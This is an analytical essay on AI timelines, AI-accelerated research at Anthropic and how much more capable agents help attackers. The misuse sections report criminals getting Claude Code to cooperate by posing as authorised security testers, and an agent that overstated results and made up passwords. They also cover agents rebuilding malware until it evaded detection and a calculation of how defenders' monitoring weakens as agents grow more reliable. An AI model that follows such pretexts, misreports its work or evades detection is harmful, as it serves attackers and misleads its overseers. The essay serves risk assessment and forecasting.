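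### Three shapes for the next decade

Growth is exponential if every doubling takes the same time. It is faster than exponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before, and it flattens if each takes much longer. All three rows of the table start from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 and a first doubling of four months. The top and bottom rows then use invented rates, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last in the top row and twice as long as the last in the bottom row.

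| Shape | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years | Time until a 2,000-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than exponential | 420 hours | 16,600 hours | 18 months |
| Steady exponential | 320 hours | 2,560 hours | 23 months |
| Flattening | 160 hours | 280 hours | 16 years |

The trend in the top row can't continue for ten years, because its doubling times add up to only 40 months and the horizon would become infinite in March 2030. In practice, something other than task length would limit the agents by then. In the bottom row, the horizon still grows by about ten hours a month and reaches 1,240 hours in 2036.

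Accelerating growth would also make early access more valuable in a staged release. If freely available agents stay eight months behind the leading ones, their horizon two years from now would be 7% of the leading agents' horizon in the top row, 25% in the middle row and 71% in the bottom row.

### How AI could speed up its own improvement

AI companies improve their models with bigger training runs and with better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. AI that helps researchers speeds up only the improvement in methods. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra estimates that methods would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Arithmetic gives the same range if bigger runs normally supply between a third and a half of progress.

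Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, the pace of progress rises with the square root of the work. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra widens her range for the increase in pace to between two and three times, which requires four to nine times as much work. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Her rough total is a tenfold speed-up, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

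AI has to keep getting better at helping researchers for progress to stay fast. If it made researchers ten times faster and then stopped improving, the rising difficulty of finding new ideas would gradually slow progress towards its old pace. Growth becomes faster than exponential only if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than enough to offset that difficulty. Economists and AI researchers do not know whether this will happen.

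Horizons could also accelerate without a change in the pace of research. Cotra suggested in March that a year-long software project may be many shorter ones, which people divide among a team. Agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might then handle projects of any size, with some agents planning and others doing the pieces. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly could itself be a two-month task.

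Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) is the fullest account from inside a company. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic also tests each new model by having it speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast eleven months later. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

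Claude was weaker at deciding what to do. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked models for a better next step. A separate Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

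How much coding agents speed up research is hard to infer from the amount of code written or from what staff say. Kwa (2026) argues that eight times as much code implies that researchers are more than twice as productive, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, though they believed it made them faster. This May, METR (2026) found that a survey of Anthropic's staff was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small. A better test is whether the models are improving faster.

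### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR produced its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and use of AI.

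METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if theIT true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

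Other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It gives two possible reasons: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration never happened.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but researchers spoke of "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

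Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic could remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in methods and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said that publishing this material could speed up other developers, which is a fair reason to withhold it. But without it, readers have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80% share, which METR itself calls substantially uncertain.

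METR took no payment, although it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

Anthropic had privately reached a similar number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The two organisations used much of the same data, so their agreement is only modest support for the estimate.

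The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress through AI as a threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

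Growth can speed up once without continuing to accelerate. A straight-line rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. If the line has become twice as steep and now stays straight, horizons will keep growing exponentially, with half the old doubling time. Growth will be faster than exponential only if the line keeps getting steeper, and about a year of scores is too little to show that.

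The scores can also be explained in more than one way. The pseudonymous dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a single jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, matched it quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that one could argue from public models alone for a single jump and no other change, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. Both accounts hold that Anthropic has sped up, but dprkay suspects that the speedup was about 1.5-fold for much of 2026 and reached twofold only recently.

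### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published five days after METR's assessment, forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human team in the world without it.

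They first separated AI's contribution from the rest. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Their computer model generates many possible futures from different assumptions, and they kept only those in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In the median one, the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, because that ruled out the most explosive futures.

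They compared this with simpler projections. One extends recent growth in "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments, and gives July or September 2027. Others give dates from late 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods use Anthropic's index or reports from its staff, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had its own data.

Three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive settings had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. The forecasters do not have a firm explanation for the miss, but the inputs they used in August account for much of it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimate was that AI doubled the speed of coding. By Cotra's reasoning, even doubling the speed of all research work would make methods improve only 1.4 times as fast, and total progress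 would be only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. Reaching a 1.7-fold pace would take four to six times as much work.

Others had expected much the same. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

When a result looks this unlikely beforehand, either the result or the model may be wrong. The February 2027 date comes from accepting METR's estimate and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If we instead trust the model's 4%, and think METR would be ten times more likely to report such a speed-up if it were real than if it weren't, the chance that it is real is about 29%. Someone who never trusted the 4% can reasonably believe METR, but should also put less trust in the dates the same model now produces.

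### What Google DeepMind and Epoch AI found

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in an October report, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

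Kavukcuoglu may have meant progress since October, or help that speeds up particular projects without yet raising the overall pace. An interview remark is weaker evidence about Google than the company's own report. Anthropic may also have accelerated while Google has not, which would fit the lower figure METR got when it included all developers.

In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, directly tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models fell short (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026).

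This is compatible with what METR found at Anthropic, because people can supply the main ideas while AI writes the code and runs the experiments much faster. But it makes 2027 look early for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would have to supply the ideas too.

### What could slow growth down

If people must still do part of the work, that part limits how much AI can speed up the whole. Suppose choosing problems and judging results takes a tenth of the time in a research project, and AI does the rest instantly. The project can then go at most ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study, reported by Ars Technica, in which teams using coding agents wrote more code but did not finish more software because of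 the same bottleneck.

Steady exponential growth is also hard to sustain. Cotra explains that companies kept up the old pace by hiring more researchers and buying more computing power every year, which made up for ideas getting harder to find. In a hypothetical case, a training run costs $1 billion today, the computing power it uses quadruples each year, and computing power per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year. The cost would pass $1 trillion in the seventh year and reach about $36 trillion after ten years.

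Companies can pay for some of this from sales. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year when he wrote in 2026. But AI Forecast Ledger cites an October report in TechCrunch that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. Using AI for research is also expensive. dprkay cites OpenAI data in which users at the 90th percentile reached $7,500 of AI use a day in August, about twice the level five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, only a few more doublings are affordable.

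Chip factories, power grids and the connections between chips could also hold back bigger training runs, even if companies can pay for them. Training tasks may be another limit. dprkay suspects that companies already spend so much of their training compute on reinforcement learning that they may not be able to double its share again. If good judgement doesn't come from more data and computing power, researchers will need a new idea, and they can't plan when they will find it.

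Favaro and Clark describe three futures in *When AI builds itself*:

1. The trend stalls because of limits like these, while today's models spread through the economy.
2. AI does most of the work of AI development, but people still set the direction and judge the results.
3. AI designs and builds its own successors, and the pace depends mainly on computing power.

The second scenario could produce either steady or accelerating growth, depending on how quickly people clear the bottlenecks. Anthropic expects something like it and thinks the first scenario is unlikely, because every capability it can measure has stayed on the same exponential curve. This is weak evidence, because a curve that later flattens can also look exponential early on.

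The limits may matter more for the 2030s than for the next two years. In the steady row of the table, agents reach 2,000-hour tasks in 23 months, long before the hypothetical training run costs $1 trillion. If growth slowed in 2031, developers and governments would already have had to decide who may use agents that can do a year's work.

### Forecasts of different milestones

Some forecasters seem decades apart because they are predicting different things. In February, METR's *Notes* summarised a simple model by Kwa that gives 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. In August, the AI Futures Project was forecasting an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An Automated Coder doesn't have to choose research directions, as a Superhuman AI Researcher does.

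*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews long-range forecasts and was written for the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the text, which people then checked and revised. Prediction markets and models based on computing power gave central dates in the 2030s for artificial general intelligence, which the review defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The latest large survey of AI researchers gave later dates, but they answered it in 2023, before coding agents were common.

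| Forecast | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company prefers AI alone to the best human researchers without AI | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | A company would sooner lose its software engineers than AI | November 2027 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | The same | January 2030 |
| Kwa, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research | About 2032 |
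| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| The same survey | Machines can take over all human labour | 2116 |

The same people gave the dates in the last two rows, which are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a question about the same milestone can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years. But both dates in the table moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the first by 13 years and the second by 48.

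The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-term questions) about whole scenarios. In the first results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in 2025, experts on average gave about a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Experts could think this whole scenario unlikely and still give a much higher chance to agents that can complete year-long coding tasks.

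Better definitions would not remove every disagreement. In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same definition and the same computer model, yet their central dates for an Automated Coder were more than two years apart. Lifland also gave a one-in-ten chance that it would arrive after October 2070. They disagreed on questions such as how much AI was already helping programmers and how quickly that help was growing. Other disputes are about the facts at Anthropic, and publishing the redacted evidence could settle some of them. But people who agree on every past measurement could still disagree about whether a trend that has held for one year, or for seven, will hold for ten.

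### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups badly underestimated how fast AI would improve, though the experts came closer, and general forecasting skill did little to help the superforecasters anticipate it.

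Cotra has forecast both too low and too high this year. In January, she predicted a 24-hour horizon by December. Within weeks, Opus 4.6's result of about 12 hours convinced her that this was much too low. In March, she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. METR's November estimate was about 40 hours. Her first forecast relied on the long-run trend, and her second gave great weight to one noisy result.

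The AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*, at first predicted faster progress than occurred. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) judged in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's speed, so that a year in the scenario took about 18 months. By August, the figure was 70% to 90%. In November, they calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario, if METR was right. Kokotajlo's central date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April, and to November 2027 in August.

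In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made the prediction more precise and gave reasons for scepticism. The forecast period has only just begun, but in June Anthropic still saw large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals in research and engineering, so the forecast will probably prove too early by Anthropic's own definition.

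The longer-range forecasts have no track record yet, and Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes. The results so far suggest that people who ignored the fast trend did worst, and that those who followed it closely still misjudged dates by months or years. I would therefore treat 2027 as a serious early possibility for automated AI research, but not as the most likely year.

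### What 2027 and 2028 could reveal

One more year of time-horizon measurements may not be enough to tell the table's three cases apart. For November 2027 they give 420, 320 and 160 hours, and METR's margin of error for a single model can be wider than that whole range. For November 2028 they give 16,600, 2,560 and 280 hours, which even a rough measurement could distinguish. But METR would first need tasks that take people months. Without them, models that can already do every task in the set could look as though they had stopped improving.

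Forecasters may be able to tell sooner from the index that METR used at Anthropic. If scores keep rising at about twice the old rate through 2027, growth is exponential with a shorter doubling time. If the rate reaches three or four times the old one, the feedback from AI research is outweighing whatever slows growth. A return to the old rate would suggest that Mythos Preview was mostly a one-off gain. Similar changes at Google would be stronger evidence than another year of Anthropic's figures alone.

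Epoch AI could repeat its test with a human method that the newest models have not seen. If the models matched that method, AI would be supplying ideas as well as labour. The AI Futures Project's forecast is even simpler to test, because by the end of 2027 it will be clear whether any leading company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Sarma and colleagues suggest two other signs that would undermine forecasts of slow progress: agents finishing software projects several weeks long without help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

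A slowdown would be harder to interpret. Anthropic has already delayed pre-training for its next model, and Amodei wants laws that would slow other companies too. If horizons grow slowly in 2028, the cause might be a technical limit, a shortage of money or a company's decision to wait. A company can reverse that decision in a day. Governments would therefore need to see how much companies are spending on training and how their unreleased models score before relaxing limits on access.

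## How much a more capable agent adds to what an attacker can do

How much an attacker gains from a more capable agent depends on what was holding them back, which may be a lack of skill or time. An agent's time horizon can therefore double without attackers doing twice as much damage.

### Skill, volume, cost and harder targets

Misuse uplift can grow in four ways, which affect different parts of the formula for the largest safe user group:

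- People with little training can attempt attacks that used to require an expert, so there are more attackers.
- Each attacker can run more attacks at once, because agents do the work between decisions.
- Each attack costs less, so poorer victims become worth attacking.
- Attackers can get into systems that were previously beyond them, so more attempts succeed and each success may do more damage.

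Suppose an attack on a small firm succeeds one time in 20. If each attempt takes $2,000 of a skilled person's time, the attacker loses money on any firm that would pay less than $40,000. If an agent can make the same attempt for $50, a firm that would pay just over $1,000 is worth attacking. There are far more small firms than large ones, so cheap agents could lead to many new victims even if they never become capable of difficult attacks. Long time horizons matter most for harder targets.

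In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, but thinks AI is unlikely to change their goals. The documented cases mostly fit that view.

### One criminal and at least 17 organisations

In the summer of 2025, a criminal used Claude Code to steal data and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. The attacks potentially hit at least 17 organisations in a month, which Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) says included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The agent searched for weakly protected systems, helped break into them and sorted the stolen files. It then studied each victim's finances to suggest a ransom and wrote the ransom note. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

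The criminal set the goal, gave Claude standing instructions on preferred methods, and told it that the work was authorised security testing. Within those instructions, Claude made many decisions, including which data to take. Anthropic concluded that one person with an agent can now have the impact of a criminal team.

In *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) found the case scary and called it a significant improvement on what was possible a few years earlier. One of his readers suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the agent's role, since AI companies like their products to look powerful. Anthropic also reports what the criminal demanded but not what the victims paid, so the demands are a poor guide to the damage.

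### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

That September, Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded.

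Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and posed as employees of security firms to get Claude to cooperate. They also approved the important steps, such as starting a break-in, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. In one example, one to four hours of the agent's work needed two to ten minutes of a person's time. At that ratio, one person could supervise 24 to 30 agents.

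In practice the number would be lower, because a person had to check the results. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, including passwords that did not work. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Goodin (2025) reported in Ars Technica that outside researchers were sceptical. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, did not believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Others compared the agent to the automated hacking toolkits used for decades. Anthropic's own account partly supports the comparison, since the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools and mainly built software to connect them to Claude. But Anthropic warns that this reliance on standard tools means less skilled groups could copy the approach.

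The share of the work an agent does also doesn't measure how much harm it adds. A government can hire skilled hackers, so this group might have broken into some of the same organisations without Claude. The marginal risk comes from the extra targets the group could attack with the same staff, and nobody outside the group knows how many there were.

### A spy group that automated its repairs

The best-documented case of 2026 is a Russian espionage operation described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The case has some independent support because the operation's activity matches public reporting on a known group, Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft had published its own account of one of the group's methods in July.

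The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone makers. Its agents researched targets, ran much of the campaign to steal passwords, and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software detected the group's malware, agents rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. The operator stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions, though people also directed the break-ins. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from one government authority in North Africa.

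Automatic rebuilding saved the Russian intelligence group time. Defenders used to slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, which forced the attackers to write new ones. But this group already had the skill to write new tools, so the case shows an increase in speed and volume, but doesn't show that beginners can now do the same.

Two other cases in the report are relevant to how much skill an attacker needs. A lone French-speaking activist broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign platform. A Chinese-speaking group, two of whose members were undergraduates, had agents search for flaws around the clock. In one month, they found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment. But one of the students had already interned at a security company, and it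 is hard to know how much the activist could have done without Claude.

These are Anthropic's most notable cases, and it says they aren't typical. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, which have stronger cyber safeguards, so these cases don't show how much its strongest models would add to what an attacker can do.

### More AI-assisted attacks, but how many more attacks?

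*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop tools such as malware. Only 6.5% had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, which requires the attacker to adapt to whatever they find.

Attackers' use of AI grew more dangerous over the year. The share of banned Claude accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half to 56% in the second. Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (0.28), which fits the idea that agents make skill less important. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Data on banned accounts also don't measure the total number of attacks.

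Software makers fixed flaws at record rates in the summer of 2026, yet by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Early in November, the head of the NCSC warned that Britain might soon have far more incidents than ever before, though experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

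Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access. The agents worked quickly, searched exhaustively and cost little, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness and gave the typical attacker no new capability. They were also easy to detect, and basic security measures would have prevented nearly all the attacks the NCSC had seen.

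These statements are compatible, because attackers who switch to agents increase the number of AI-assisted attacks even if they do little more damage than before. If a gang makes 100 attacks by hand one year and 120 with agents the next, AI-assisted attacks rise from zero to 120, but victims face only 20 more attacks. So far, the British evidence is much stronger for attacks becoming more numerous and cheaper than for attackers succeeding against harder targets. The clearest evidence about harder targets comes from simulations.

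### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI builds simulated company networks and tells a model to take them over without human help. Taking over one network, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test does not cover breaking in.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. It failed on another network, "Cooling Tower", which represents an organisation with industrial control systems. A newer version of the model later solved both.

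| Model | Network | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

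Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. A result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the difference between 3 and 6 successes could be due to chance.

AISI also found that larger token budgets substantially improved both older and newer models, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it neared the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run of that size cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. Both amounts are trivial for a gang that demands ransoms of $75,000.

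The Last Ones was deliberately vulnerable. AISI built Zero Energy as a harder test, with stronger security and no planted attack route. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, although The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the model nearly completed The Last Ones. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

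*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching. The Last Ones also had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms.

Other tests suggest that stealth has improved less than the ability to attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on individual skills. The success rate for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% with Sol to 100% with Astra, while the rate for avoiding detection rose from 51% to 52%. Irregular concluded that Astra could seriously threaten real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

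### Thirty-two steps in a row

Small gains in reliability can have large effects when an attack has many steps. Suppose an attack needs 32 steps, the agent gets one try at each, and the chance of success at each step doesn't depend on the others. If that chance is p, the whole attack succeeds with probability p³². An agent with 90% reliability per step succeeds about 3% of the time. At 95% it succeeds 19% of the time, and at 99% about 72%, which is 21 times as often as at 90%.

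In practice, an agent can usually try again. With two tries at each step, an agent that is 90% reliable per try gets through 99% of steps and completes 72% of attacks. Even an agent that fails half its tries can complete 97% of attacks if it gets ten tries per step. Because the simulated networks had no penalty for mistakes, a larger token budget mostly gave the agent more tries.

On a real network, a failed try may alert the defenders. Suppose each try at a step succeeds with probability p, and the defenders notice a share c of failures and end the attack whenever they do. An agent that keeps trying will then get through the step with probability p / (p + (1 − p) × c). The table gives the chance of completing all 32 steps.

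| Success per try | Defenders notice every failure | They notice half | They notice a tenth | They notice none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 18% | 70% | 100% |
| 95% | 19% | 44% | 85% | 100% |
| 99% | 72% | 85% | 97% | 100% |

Defenders who notice half of all failures stop most attacks by the agent with 90% reliability, but only 15% of attacks by the one with 99%. Monitoring for mistakes therefore becomes much less effective as agents become more reliable. The NCSC found that today's agents are easy to detect, but later ones may not be. Two agents with perfect scores on an undefended network could also perform very differently against real defenders, depending on how many mistakes each made along the way.

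Steps also differ in difficulty. Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average. If every step were equally hard and any error ended the attempt, that average would imply about 95% reliability per step and one complete success in every five attempts. Opus 4.6 made ten attempts and completed none. Under those assumptions, this would happen by chance about 9% of the time, but AISI also saw models stall partway through the attack, which suggests that a few steps were much harder than the rest.

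A single hard step can make progress look sudden. If an agent almost always succeeds at 31 steps but has a 5% chance at the remaining one, it completes about 5% of attacks. A new model that has learned that step will complete nearly all of them. This may be why GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and its successor always did. A steady trend in time horizons would give defenders little warning of such a jump.

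A human expert can also supply the one step where the agent gets stuck and leave the other 31 to the agent, while a beginner who is stuck at the same step gets nothing. Today's agents may therefore help skilled attackers most, and beginners may catch up quickly once agents can do every step. Real networks may also offer several ways in. If two independent routes each have a 19% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 34%.

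### Attacks that need hands

Amodei worries more about biological weapons than about hacking. An agent can't retry laboratory work for a few cents, and a failed experiment may take someone a week and use up a batch of materials. The person may not know what went wrong, and the model has only the information that the person tells or shows it.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks modelled on part of the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use language models, while the others could use the internet without such models. About four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with about five in the other group (6.6%).

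So few participants finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The novices with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A 1.4-fold gain on each of three tasks would nearly triple the chance of completing all three, but the trial found no such gain in the whole sequence.

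This is evidence against a large effect from the models of mid-2025, and it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's measurements, which had suggested that the chance of success doubled or tripled. Tests of written plans can easily overstate what people can do in the lab. But the trial provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, and a determined attacker could spend longer than its participants did.

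An attacker can cause physical harm through software without laboratory skill if a computer already controls the equipment. Mythos Preview at first failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems before it reached the industrial controls. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, criminals who had broken into an energy company claimed they could change the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Hacking tests are a better guide to harms like these than laboratory trials with novices.

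### From test scores to expected harm

To compare such risks, an assessor has to estimate harm from test results. The traditional equation multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. Guru and colleagues deliberately add their components instead, giving each attacker a score from 0 to 100, so someone who builds working malware with Claude still gets a worrying score if there is no known victim. The score helps Anthropic decide whom to investigate, but Guru and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. A rise in scores also doesn't show that damage has risen by the same proportion.

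In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of attack, splitting each into steps. For each kind, they asked how an AI system with a given score on two hacking benchmarks would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. Human experts and language models simulating experts gave estimates with uncertainty ranges. The researchers then sampled many combinations of values from those ranges to estimate the spread of possible harm.

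Suppose 100 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $500,000 of damage. The expected harm is $50 million a year. Assessors then judge that a new agent will add 20 gangs, double each gang's attempts and raise the success rate to 3%. Expected harm rises to $180 million a year, so the agent's marginal risk is $130 million. But if the estimates of gangs, attempts and success rate could each be half or twice the true figure, the annual harm with the agent could be anywhere from $22.5 million, which is less than the $50 million expected without it, to $1.44 billion.

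The benchmark score is the only one of these inputs that anyone can measure accurately before release. Records of past attacks give a rough idea of the damage each successful attack does, although many victims never report their losses. Experts have to judge how a score on an undefended test translates into success against a real company, and the table of 32 steps suggests how wrong they could be. They know even less about how many people would start attacking if it became easy, or how many would have used another tool anyway.

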